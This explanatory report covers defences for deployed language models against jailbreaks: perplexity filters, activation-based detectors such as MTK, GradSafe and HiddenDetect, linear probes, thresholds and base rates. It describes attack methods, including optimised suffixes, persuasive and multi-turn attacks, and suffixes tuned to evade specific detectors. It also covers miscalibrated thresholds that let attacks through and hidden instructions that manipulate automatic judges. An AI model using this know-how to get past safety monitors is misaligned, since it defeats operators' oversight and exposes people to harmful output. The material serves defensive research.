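# Anomaly detection and self-correction as defences for deployed language models

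## What are these defences, and what are they meant to stop?

Anomaly detection and self-correction are two ways to protect a deployed language model (one that a company has opened to customers or the public) against people who try to get forbidden material out of it. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but the models sometimes comply anyway. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safety training or its operator's policy forbids.

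Training sometimes fails, so companies put further checks around the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers around GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026: trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system as a whole, and offline work to detect and disrupt abusers.

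Some of the most elaborate defences target a narrow set of dangers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the classifiers that the company put on its Claude Opus 4 model, at first only against biological weapons. Because making such a weapon takes a long time and many separate questions, Anthropic worried less about a single leaked fact than about a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that works reliably on question after question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly argues that one reply slipping past one layer matters less because an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. By that standard, a defence can let through an occasional answer and still be effective. The standard would not suit replies that encourage self-harm, because a single one can do the damage.

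### Where a check can sit

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how chemists got from snake venom to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and pastes in the amino-acid sequence of a venom protein, a string of several dozen capital letters without spaces. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts the real history, in which scientists isolated toxic components of venom that make blood pressure crash.

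The earliest place for a check is the prompt. A program can read the student's message before the model does any work, so blocking it wastes no computing on a reply. However, the program can only use the question to decide.

The model then turns the message into internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A check can read these with almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. OpenAI also reads activations in higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. When the activations indicate that harmful content is likely to follow, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check reads the content,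 then resumes or stops the text.

A defence can also check the reply as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads each new batch of tokens together with the question, because some replies look innocent on their own. Including the question can also help the student who asks about the history of a drug, since it makes a paragraph on how venom lowers blood pressure look less suspicious.

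A company can also wait for the finished reply and check it before showing it to the user. Guardrails, OpenAI's toolkit for developers, does this by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that the user sees nothing until every check has finished. Streaming the text at once is faster but risks showing something that a check would have stopped. As a compromise, Amazon's cloud service by default holds back each part of a reply until it has scanned that part, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The delays are large enough to tempt a company away from the safest setting. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test in which streaming shortened the average wait for the first token by 85%.

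The remaining places to check are the whole conversation and the account's history. A conversation check would read the student's next ten questions along with the first. For accounts, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising single interactions and then analysing the summaries to find misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Such checks need stored records. Anthropic began to keep data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each interaction right after analysing it cannot connect that activity.

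### Three ways of deciding

An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs, internal states or outputs look like and flags departures from them. One simple version uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Anthropic also looks for anomalies in accounts, such as a sudden spike in activity compared with typical use.

A safety classifier learns from labelled examples to decide whether a prompt, reply or conversation breaks a policy. To make the examples for Opus 4's classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, possibly permissible but close to dangerous, and plainly permissible. It then generated artificial prompts and replies for each group and trained the classifiers on them.

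In a self-check, a model judges whether a prompt or its own answer is safe. NVIDIA's guardrail software, for example, includes a self-check on output that can block a reply partway through. In self-correction, the model changes its answer, either while writing it or afterwards. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on prompts and defences against them, similarly distinguishes detection, which flags a problem without changing anything, from mitigation, which alters the input, the model's internal state or the reply.

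A detector of unusual text can stop a harmless request and pass a harmful one. It could well flag the student's question, because a long run of capital letters is very far from ordinary English. But it would pass a polite, grammatical note asking why a laboratory experiment keeps failing, even if the sender wanted to turn a respiratory virus into a weapon, because honest virologists write notes like that all the time. Anthropic warns that sophisticated malicious actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

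A safety classifier has a better chance of catching the second user, because it can learn the subject matter. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra, for example, restricts help with troubleshooting respiratory-virus experiments. But a broad rule about subject matter also catches the student. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that many harmless questions would go to a weaker model instead. After the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, these diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Even closer reading won't settle every case, because legitimate and criminal attempts to break into a network can involve the same actions, as Anthropic points out in its 2026 draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks. They differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization, and the text may not show either.

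Experiments support the distinction between strange and harmful prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. On three of the four small open models they tried, prompts from one family of attacks had fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts did, so they looked safer than harmless prompts when judged by resemblance to known harm. MTK still tended to rank the attack prompts as more suspicious, because it measures how far a prompt departs from the usual pattern in any direction.

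### What a defence sees of an attack

Some attackers use a computer search to tune a string of odd characters, then attach it to a request to make the model comply. A check on the prompt may detect such a string for the same reason it detects the student's protein.

Persuasion-style attacks use social influence, such as appeals to authority, reasons or commitment, instead of technical tricks. Their wording is fluent and need not look strange, so a defence has to detect the purpose of the request, which can stay the same however the request is worded.

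Authors use "iterative" for two kinds of attack. An attacker may refine a prompt over separate tries, reading each refusal and rewriting the request, often with the help of a second language model. Or the attacker may escalate within one conversation, starting with something innocent and moving by small steps. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, the computer scientist Kai Shu names attacks over several turns as a particular weakness of language models. Signs of refinement appear in the account's history, or across several accounts, while the prompt that finally works may look like any other fluent request. Escalation is visible over the course of the conversation, even if no single message is alarming.

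Some tests combine the two. In OpenAI's multi-turn evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers adjust their strategy in response to the model's answers. OpenAI scores the model by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. With *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence in place. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test such attackers. They ran twelve families of published jailbreak prompts, including odd suffixes, persuasive paraphrases and prompts refined by an attacking model, and nobody had tuned these against the detectors. Their detection rates therefore measure how well the detectors work before anyone has tried to evade them.

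### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold above which the system acts. The invented counts below are for a detector that has scored 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks.

| Detector's score | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 90 | 40 |
| Low | 900 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

With the threshold between middle and high, the detector flags 40 of the 100 attacks, a detection rate (or true-positive rate) of 40%. It also flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1%. If the operator lowers the threshold to include the middle band, the detection rate rises to 80% and the false-positive rate to 10%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, this change would raise the number of daily false alarms from 10,000 to 100,000.

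In practice, engineers first decide what share of harmless prompts they will accept being flagged by mistake. They then run the detector on a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set the thresholds for their first comparison of systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A threshold chosen this way produces the intended false alarm rate only if the sample resembles the traffic the system later receives.

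AUROC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless case, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the invented detector it is about 0.87. An attack in the high band outranks nearly every harmless prompt and one in the middle band outranks most of them, while an attack in the low band can at best tie with the 900 harmless prompts in that band. Even a respectable AUROC like this one doesn't show that the stricter setting misses 60 attacks out of 100, because it is the same whichever threshold the operator picks.

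Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Suppose the 100 attacks were ten tries at each of ten goals, and the system blocks any attack that the detector scores high. Sixty attacks get past the detector. The model refuses 48 of these and answers 12, and the 12 answers cover six of the goals. The attack success rate is then 12% per attempt and 60% per goal, so readers can't interpret a study's figure unless the study names the unit.

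The figure also depends on what counts as a forbidden result. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter test of giving help that someone could act on. They therefore treat their detection rates as a measure of attack prompts spotted, not harmful answers prevented.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

A flag need not lead to a refusal. Real-time checks can block a reply before it reaches the user, but they must run quickly and use little computing power. Offline monitors examine stored traffic afterwards. Anthropic found that they perform better without these limits, though they cannot intervene immediately. Instead, they measure how often the real-time checks fail, count false alarms, and collect new jailbreaks for retraining the classifiers. People can also review the results at this stage. Microsoft,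 for example, tracks how often and how severely a customer's traffic on Azure triggers the content filters, and authorized employees may then confirm or correct the automatic judgement.

Companies have also built responses that fall between blocking a request and merely logging it. Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, hand the request to a less capable model, or warn the account's owner and, in severe cases, close the account. A system can also escalate a request for closer checking. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a lightweight first classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computing, whereas refusing 10% of all requests would make the system unusable.

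A published rate therefore means little unless you know what happens after a flag. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic in a trial run. This is not strictly a false-positive rate, because it includes any real attacks that the system correctly flagged.

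## How does an anomaly detector recognise an attack?

The simplest anomaly detector for prompts measures perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens) )

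The sum runs over all *n* tokens, and the logarithm is natural. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

Suppose a request consists of 20 tokens of ordinary English with an average log-probability of −3. Its perplexity is exp(3), or about 20. An attacker then appends 20 garbled tokens that average −8. The average over all 40 tokens falls to −5.5 and the perplexity rises to about 245, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would block the prompt. But if the same garbled tokens follow 180 fluent ones, the average is only −3.5 and the perplexity is about 33, well below the threshold.

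A windowed filter deals with this dilution by scoring short stretches of text separately. A window that covers only garbled tokens has a perplexity of about 2,980, however much fluent text surrounds it.

### What perplexity catches

In 2023, two groups tested whether perplexity could be used to detect attacks, soon after other researchers published a way to tune suffixes by computer search. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used that method to make 1,407 attack prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also raised scores.

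Length helps to detect a suffix attack, because the attack adds a long string to a whole request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. Because it learned from labelled attacks, this version was no longer a pure anomaly detector. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text.

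Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared a filter on the whole prompt with one that used windows of 10 tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so by design both filters let all of those requests through and left the model to refuse them. Both filters caught nearly all the machine-made suffixes on five small open models, but the windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions and the whole-prompt filter about 6%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, though they saw some value in passing flagged prompts to another defence.

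They also tested an attacker who knew of the filter and searched for suffixes that were both effective and predictable. About 20% of these suffixes got past the windowed filter, but they worked hardly better than asking the model directly. That result depended on the search methods of 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported an adapted attack that succeeded against a strongly safety-trained model behind a windowed filter.

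Perplexity remains attractive because a well-built filter may add no computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a model already computes the necessary probabilities. The paper tested a filter against instructions hidden in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. The filter did extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable instructions. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* judges individual tokens and takes their neighbours into account, which could help a system locate an adversarial suffix instead of flagging the whole prompt.

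None of these refinements helps much with a persuasive attack. If someone claims to be a hospital toxicologist and gives three sensible reasons for needing a dangerous recipe, each word is about as predictable as in an honest letter, so no window of text stands out. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks, of which 346 were successful jailbreaks, and the detector flagged no records at any of five thresholds. A threshold low enough to catch such prompts would also flag ordinary English.

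### Why a fluent attack may still leave a trace

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-2-7B. The activations for one token at one layer are called its hidden state. The last token's hidden state draws on the whole prompt, so many detectors use it as a summary.

The toxicologist's story changes the wording around the request, but the model still has to identify which substance the user wants in order to answer. Some of that information should therefore appear in the hidden states. Safety training may add to this signal, since it trains the model to treat such requests differently. An internal detector looks for the signal even when the model complies.

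Hidden states depend only on the text and the model, however, so they can't supply facts about the sender that the text leaves out.

### Following a prompt's neighbours

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues examined, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They expected a jailbreak prompt to start near harmful requests, because it contains one, and to drift towards harmless prompts in later layers as the disguise takes effect. In their plots, prompts from one family of attacks leaned towards the harmful side around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the harmless side after about layer 22.

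To measure this movement, MTK stores the last token's hidden state at every layer for each prompt in its reference bank. The harmful prompts in the bank are plain requests, so the defender needs no examples of jailbreaks.

When a new prompt arrives, MTK sorts the whole bank at each layer by distance from that prompt. It then finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in the list. If they occupy the first ten places, the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful references come before all of them, it is 25.5. Tehabsim and colleagues write the general rule as

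*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) × Σ *m*

where *k* is the number of harmless neighbours, normally ten, and *m* is the number of harmful references ahead of each one. MTK discards the distances themselves and keeps only one rank per layer. For Llama-2-7B, the prompt becomes a list of 32 numbers.

An isolation forest, a collection of decision trees built largely at random, then tests whether the list is unusual. To grow a tree, the program picks a layer and a cut-off at random and splits a sample of harmless prompts by whether their rank at that layer is above or below the cut-off. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every prompt is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. An outlier often takes far fewer splits to separate than a prompt whose ranks are similar to those of many others.

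If nearly all harmless prompts have a rank between 5.5 and 9 at layer 18, with a few near 30, a random cut-off will often fall in the wide gap between the two groups. A new prompt with a rank of 25.5 then lands on the side with few examples, where the tree soon has none left to divide. MTK runs the new prompt through 500 such trees and converts the average number of cuts into a score, with fewer cuts indicating a more anomalous prompt.

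Zhang and colleagues trained the forest only on harmless lists, so it is a true anomaly detector and can flag a prompt even for having too few harmful neighbours. The complete system still needs harmful examples, because the ranks depend on the 800 harmful references.

MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940 across four small open models and ten kinds of attack, and the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations. Its AUROC for persuasive rewrites of harmful requests ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, so those prompts left some trace. However, when Tehabsim and colleagues allowed 1% false positives, none of the internal detectors they tested, including MTK, caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

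Zhang and colleagues were particularly concerned about harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of machine-made suffix attacks on Llama-2 and flagged only 2% of these harmless prompts. The reference bank contained 200 prompts from the same collection as the test, which may have helped. Still, when the researchers added similar examples to the training data of seven competing detectors, false alarms fell but most also caught fewer attacks.

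The choice of references matters more than the headline result suggests. Average AUROC across three attacks on Llama-2 fell from 0.938 to 0.838 when the detector had 200 harmless and 200 harmful references instead of 800 of each. Using one of two other standard anomaly detectors instead of the isolation forest lowered the original 0.938 to 0.878 or 0.814. The method still works after these changes, but a company would have to choose and check the reference prompts as carefully as the algorithm.

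Other designs learn from harmless material alone. *Trust The Typical* (2026) maps acceptable prompts into a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then flags anything far from them. It can therefore flag a request about an unusual subject even when the spelling and grammar are normal. The system learned from safe English text but transferred to more than 14 languages. Across 18 benchmarks, it produced up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models.

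*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes LoD, a detector for models that accept images as well as text. Zhang and colleagues also class it as an anomaly detector fitted to harmless internal features. On one such model, LLaVA, LoD's average AUROC was 0.9999 over five attacks, which included hiding requests in images and altering images by computer search. This near-perfect score may reflect how far those inputs lie from ordinary pictures and questions as much as how good the detector is.

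### Detectors that look for known signs

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also works inside the model, but it checks whether a prompt resembles harmful ones, not whether it departs from normal ones. It relies on gradients, the quantities that engineers use to adjust a model during training. The gradient measures how much, and in which direction, a small change to each of the model's internal weights would change the model's error.

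The detector pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that pair without changing the model. The gradient shows roughly how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to agree. Xie and colleagues found that the gradients for unsafe prompts pointed in similar directions on certain groups of weights, while those for safe prompts did not.

GradSafe needs only two safe and two unsafe prompts to find the groups of model parameters it checks. It stores the average unsafe gradient for each group and uses cosine similarity to compare it with the gradient of every new prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. GradSafe flags the prompt if the average similarity across groups exceeds a threshold.

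On ToxicChat, a collection of labelled prompts from real users, GradSafe used four well-chosen examples and found 67% of the unsafe prompts. About a quarter of its flags were false alarms. Llama Guard, a classifier trained on roughly 10,000 labelled examples, found 40%, with about the same share of false alarms. But GradSafe has to compute gradients by running calculations backwards through the model, an extra step that a detector reading hidden states doesn't need.

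*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks models that take images and text for signs that they are inclined to refuse. It uses a list of words that often appear in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". At each layer, the detector converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, using the same conversion that normally produces the model's next word. It then measures how closely those scores match the refusal words.

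Some layers are more useful than others, so Jiang and colleagues compared a few safe and unsafe prompts and kept the range of layers where the difference was larger than at the final layer. HiddenDetect adds up the refusal signal over that range. On three models, its average AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 for perplexity.

In the experiments, jailbreak prompts also produced a weaker refusal signal than direct requests. The signal peaked in later layers, and later still when the prompt included an image. HiddenDetect relies on the model's remaining tendency to refuse, so an attack that removes this tendency also removes the signal. More persuasive attacks might therefore be harder to detect.

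A linear probe, the weighted sum of activations that Cunningham and colleagues used, is trained on labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. This adjusts the weights until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. The weights define a single direction in the space of hidden states, and a prompt's score depends on how far it lies along that direction. A very strange prompt can therefore score low if it is strange in some other way, though an isolation forest might flag it.

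Tehabsim and colleagues trained a probe on the same 1,600 references that MTK uses. They chose the best layer by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the references and testing on the rest, then trained the final probe on all of them. The harmful references were plain requests, so the probe, like MTK, had to detect jailbreaks without any examples of them. It separated the harmful references from the others well but missed many attacks from some families.

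More elaborate supervised methods follow the same principle. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) stack the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array and, without using labels, break it down into a small number of recurring patterns. Each prompt then has a short list of numbers giving the strength of each pattern. A classifier learns from labelled jailbreak and harmless prompts which combinations of strengths are suspicious.

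Kadali and Papalexakis also used the patterns to block jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and skipped the layers where the signs of a jailbreak were strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

Like anomaly detectors, supervised detectors trained on known attacks can catch new kinds, but apparently less well as the attacks become less familiar. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a text classifier while withholding one type of jailbreak at a time. When they withheld prompts that told the model to act as a superior system, the classifier missed none of them, probably because related tricks remained in the training data. When they withheld prompts built on moral arguments, the most distinct type, it missed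 8%, compared with under 2% when every type was represented in training.

### Following uncertainty through the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how uncertain a model's predictions are from one token to the next. Their measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely and all others impossible, the entropy is about 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, it falls to about 0.17. Entropy measures only how widely the prediction was spread, so unlike perplexity it does not depend on which token actually came next.

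A model normally makes its prediction at the final layer. Nikolenko and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores directly to hidden states from earlier layers. This gave them a rough prediction at eight depths for each position in the prompt, so they could see whether uncertainty rose or fell as the prompt went on.

If four successive entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, two of the three steps go down, so the fraction of downward steps, which the researchers call monotonicity, is 2/3. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions. Five of the six pairs go down and one goes up, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. Neither score depends on the size of the changes, so both are easier to compare between models than average entropy.

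About 69% of the way through the layers, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b. Kendall's τ scored lower on the first two but varied less between models, at 0.75 to 0.80 on all three. The signal was generally weaker at the final layer, where Kendall's τ on Gemma fell from 0.796 to 0.458, slightly worse than chance.

This method doesn't fit neatly into either kind of detector. It trains no classifier, but someone has to determine whether the entropy of harmful prompts falls or rises. It tended to fall on Llama and Qwen and rise on Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction from separate data and kept it fixed, so the score measures movement in a known harmful direction rather than any departure from normal.

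The high figures also came from fairly easy comparisons between harmful requests and harmless prompts that were mostly ordinary conversation. When the researchers used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUROC of monotonicity fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. The score appears to depend more on a prompt's form than on its purpose.

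Nikolenko and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They say that prompt length, ambiguity and how words are split into tokens also affect entropy. They leave testing against attackers who know about the method to future work.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on MTK and several earlier detectors. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, then tuned suffixes by computer to produce a harmful reply without being flagged. They had set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The detection rates were as follows.

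| Detector | Ordinary suffixes, Llama-2 | Suffixes tuned against it, Llama-2 | Suffixes tuned against it, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

Few customers of a commercial service could mount this attack, because they can't inspect the model's weights. Even so, the collapse of HiddenDetect and GradSafe shows that good results on old attacks guarantee little about new ones. Both detectors measure a fixed quantity, which an attacker can use a computer search to push in the direction they want.

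MTK's ranks change in jumps as references swap places, so the attacker cannot calculate which small change to the prompt would lower the score. To attack MTK, Zhang and colleagues had to use substitutes that only approximate its measurements. In the tests in the table, 17% of attempts on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection by MTK. The averages for four earlier detectors were 60% and 88%.

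Jain and colleagues recount that some image-recognition defences appeared strong because they stalled the attacker's search, and that researchers overcame them by changing the search. MTK may resist attacks partly for the same reason. Its designers tried three substitute measures, more than are tried on many defences, but an outside team with a different search method could still find a better substitute.

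### Looking for strange replies

There is much less evidence for anomaly detection on replies. Perplexity is a poor signal there because a model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives fairly high probabilities. Its own answers will therefore usually have low perplexity when measured with that model, even if they are clear, well-organised instructions for something dangerous.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured perplexity over 10-token windows in answers that had been manipulated to win higher marks from an automatic judge, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of untouched answers. Sixteen people also tried to spot the manipulation. They caught at least 95% of answers containing stock phrases, such as appeals to authority. But when the manipulation worked through hidden instructions to the model, they marked only 14% of answers as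 attacked, against 12% of untouched ones. These results suggest that an attack can produce a reply that looks normal, though they don't measure how well a detector finds harmful content.

Another approach compares several replies to the same prompt. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own, includes a project on semantic entropy. A program samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. The initial hypothesis was that a jailbreak makes the answers inconsistent by creating a conflict between safety training and the instruction to help.

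If five out of ten answers refuse and five comply, the semantic entropy is about 0.69. If all ten refuse, it is zero, but it is also zero if all ten comply in the same way. The project encountered a version of this problem, which it called the consistency confound, and drew up new hypotheses to test whether near-identical answers explained most of the missed attacks. This detector could be worst at detecting the most reliable jailbreak. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

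*Trust The Typical* offers a more practical route, since its detector can check text repeatedly while the model is writing. In a test on large workloads, even frequent checks added less than 6% overhead. Because the detector assesses meaning, it could in principle detect when a fluent reply moves away from acceptable subjects. However, the paper's main results come from benchmarks of harmful and harmless text, and low overhead during generation does not establish what share of dangerous replies the detector would stop.

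## How many attacks does a detector catch when false alarms must be rare?

Nearly all conversations with chatbots are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table below.) A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be harmful.

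Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the detector's precision:

precision = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of all conversations that are harmful, known as the base rate or prevalence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to systems that detect computer break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

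The table shows the precision of an invented detector at three thresholds.

| Harmful conversations | Loose threshold: 90% detection, 5% false positives | Middle threshold: 80% detection, 1% false positives | Strict threshold: 50% detection, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 7.4% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 45% | 83% |

Each step towards a looser threshold adds more false alarms per extra catch than the last. When 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 300 more harmful conversations a day and adds about 90,000 false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches only 100 more and adds about 400,000 false alarms, or 4,000 for each extra catch. An operator might accept 4,000 false alarms to stop someone building a biological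 weapon, but not to stop a rude joke.

Real base rates are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the frequency of another kind of rare event, signs of mental distress. About 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can significantly change such numbers. In the invented service, for example, the detector would raise 100,000 flags a day at the middle threshold even if there were no harmful conversations, and 1,000 harmful conversations would increase that total by less than 1%, so the number of flags is almost useless for estimating how common attacks are.

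A detector that looks good at one base rate can be nearly useless at another. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that an AI system is about to do something unethical, and it reports precision when 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that only just met both conditions would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If only 1 case in 10,000 were bad, its precision would fall from 70% to about 0.3%.

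Checking in two stages helps. In the production trial of Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a linear probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. On the invented service, that would be 550,000 conversations a day. If they included nearly all the harmful ones, about 1 in 550 would be harmful. They would still be harder to classify than a random sample with the same base rate, because the remaining harmless conversations are the ones that look most like attacks. The complete system's flag rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 flags a day. At least 4,000 of them would be false, even if the system caught every harmful conversation.

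### Setting the threshold on the wrong prompts

These calculations assume that the operator knows the false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues checked that assumption for four detectors that work inside the model (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) and for windowed perplexity. They ran each detector on four open chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

They set every threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. Depending on the model, MTK, which follows a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts. The linear probe flagged 12% to 20%, windowed perplexity 12% to 17%, and GradSafe 8% to 30%. HiddenDetect came closest to the target, at 3% to 10%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and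 model exceeded 5%.

Chance explains only part of the gap. The researchers set each threshold using 200 Dolly prompts, and a sample that small could push the actual false-alarm rate up to about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. When they calibrated MTK on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. The kind of prompt matters more. Dolly's tidy instructions received lower suspicion scores than the messages that real people type, so the thresholds were too low. Dolly also supplied some of the harmless examples that MTK and the probe learn from, which may have made its prompts look especially normal to those two detectors.

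Much of the detectors' apparent success came from flagging more inputs of every kind, including harmless ones. Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the probe's detection rate on Vicuna fell from 77% to 40%.

A detector can also refuse less traffic in production than it was calibrated to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. A company could then lower its threshold and catch more attacks without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

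Even a sample of a company's own traffic can mislead if people later use the model differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Because attacks are rare, the team gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing thresholds. It chose the thresholds using short prompts, then tested most of the probes on harmless coding requests padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.0% on short prompts to 13.6% on long ones, and another's rose from 1.1% to 82.1%.

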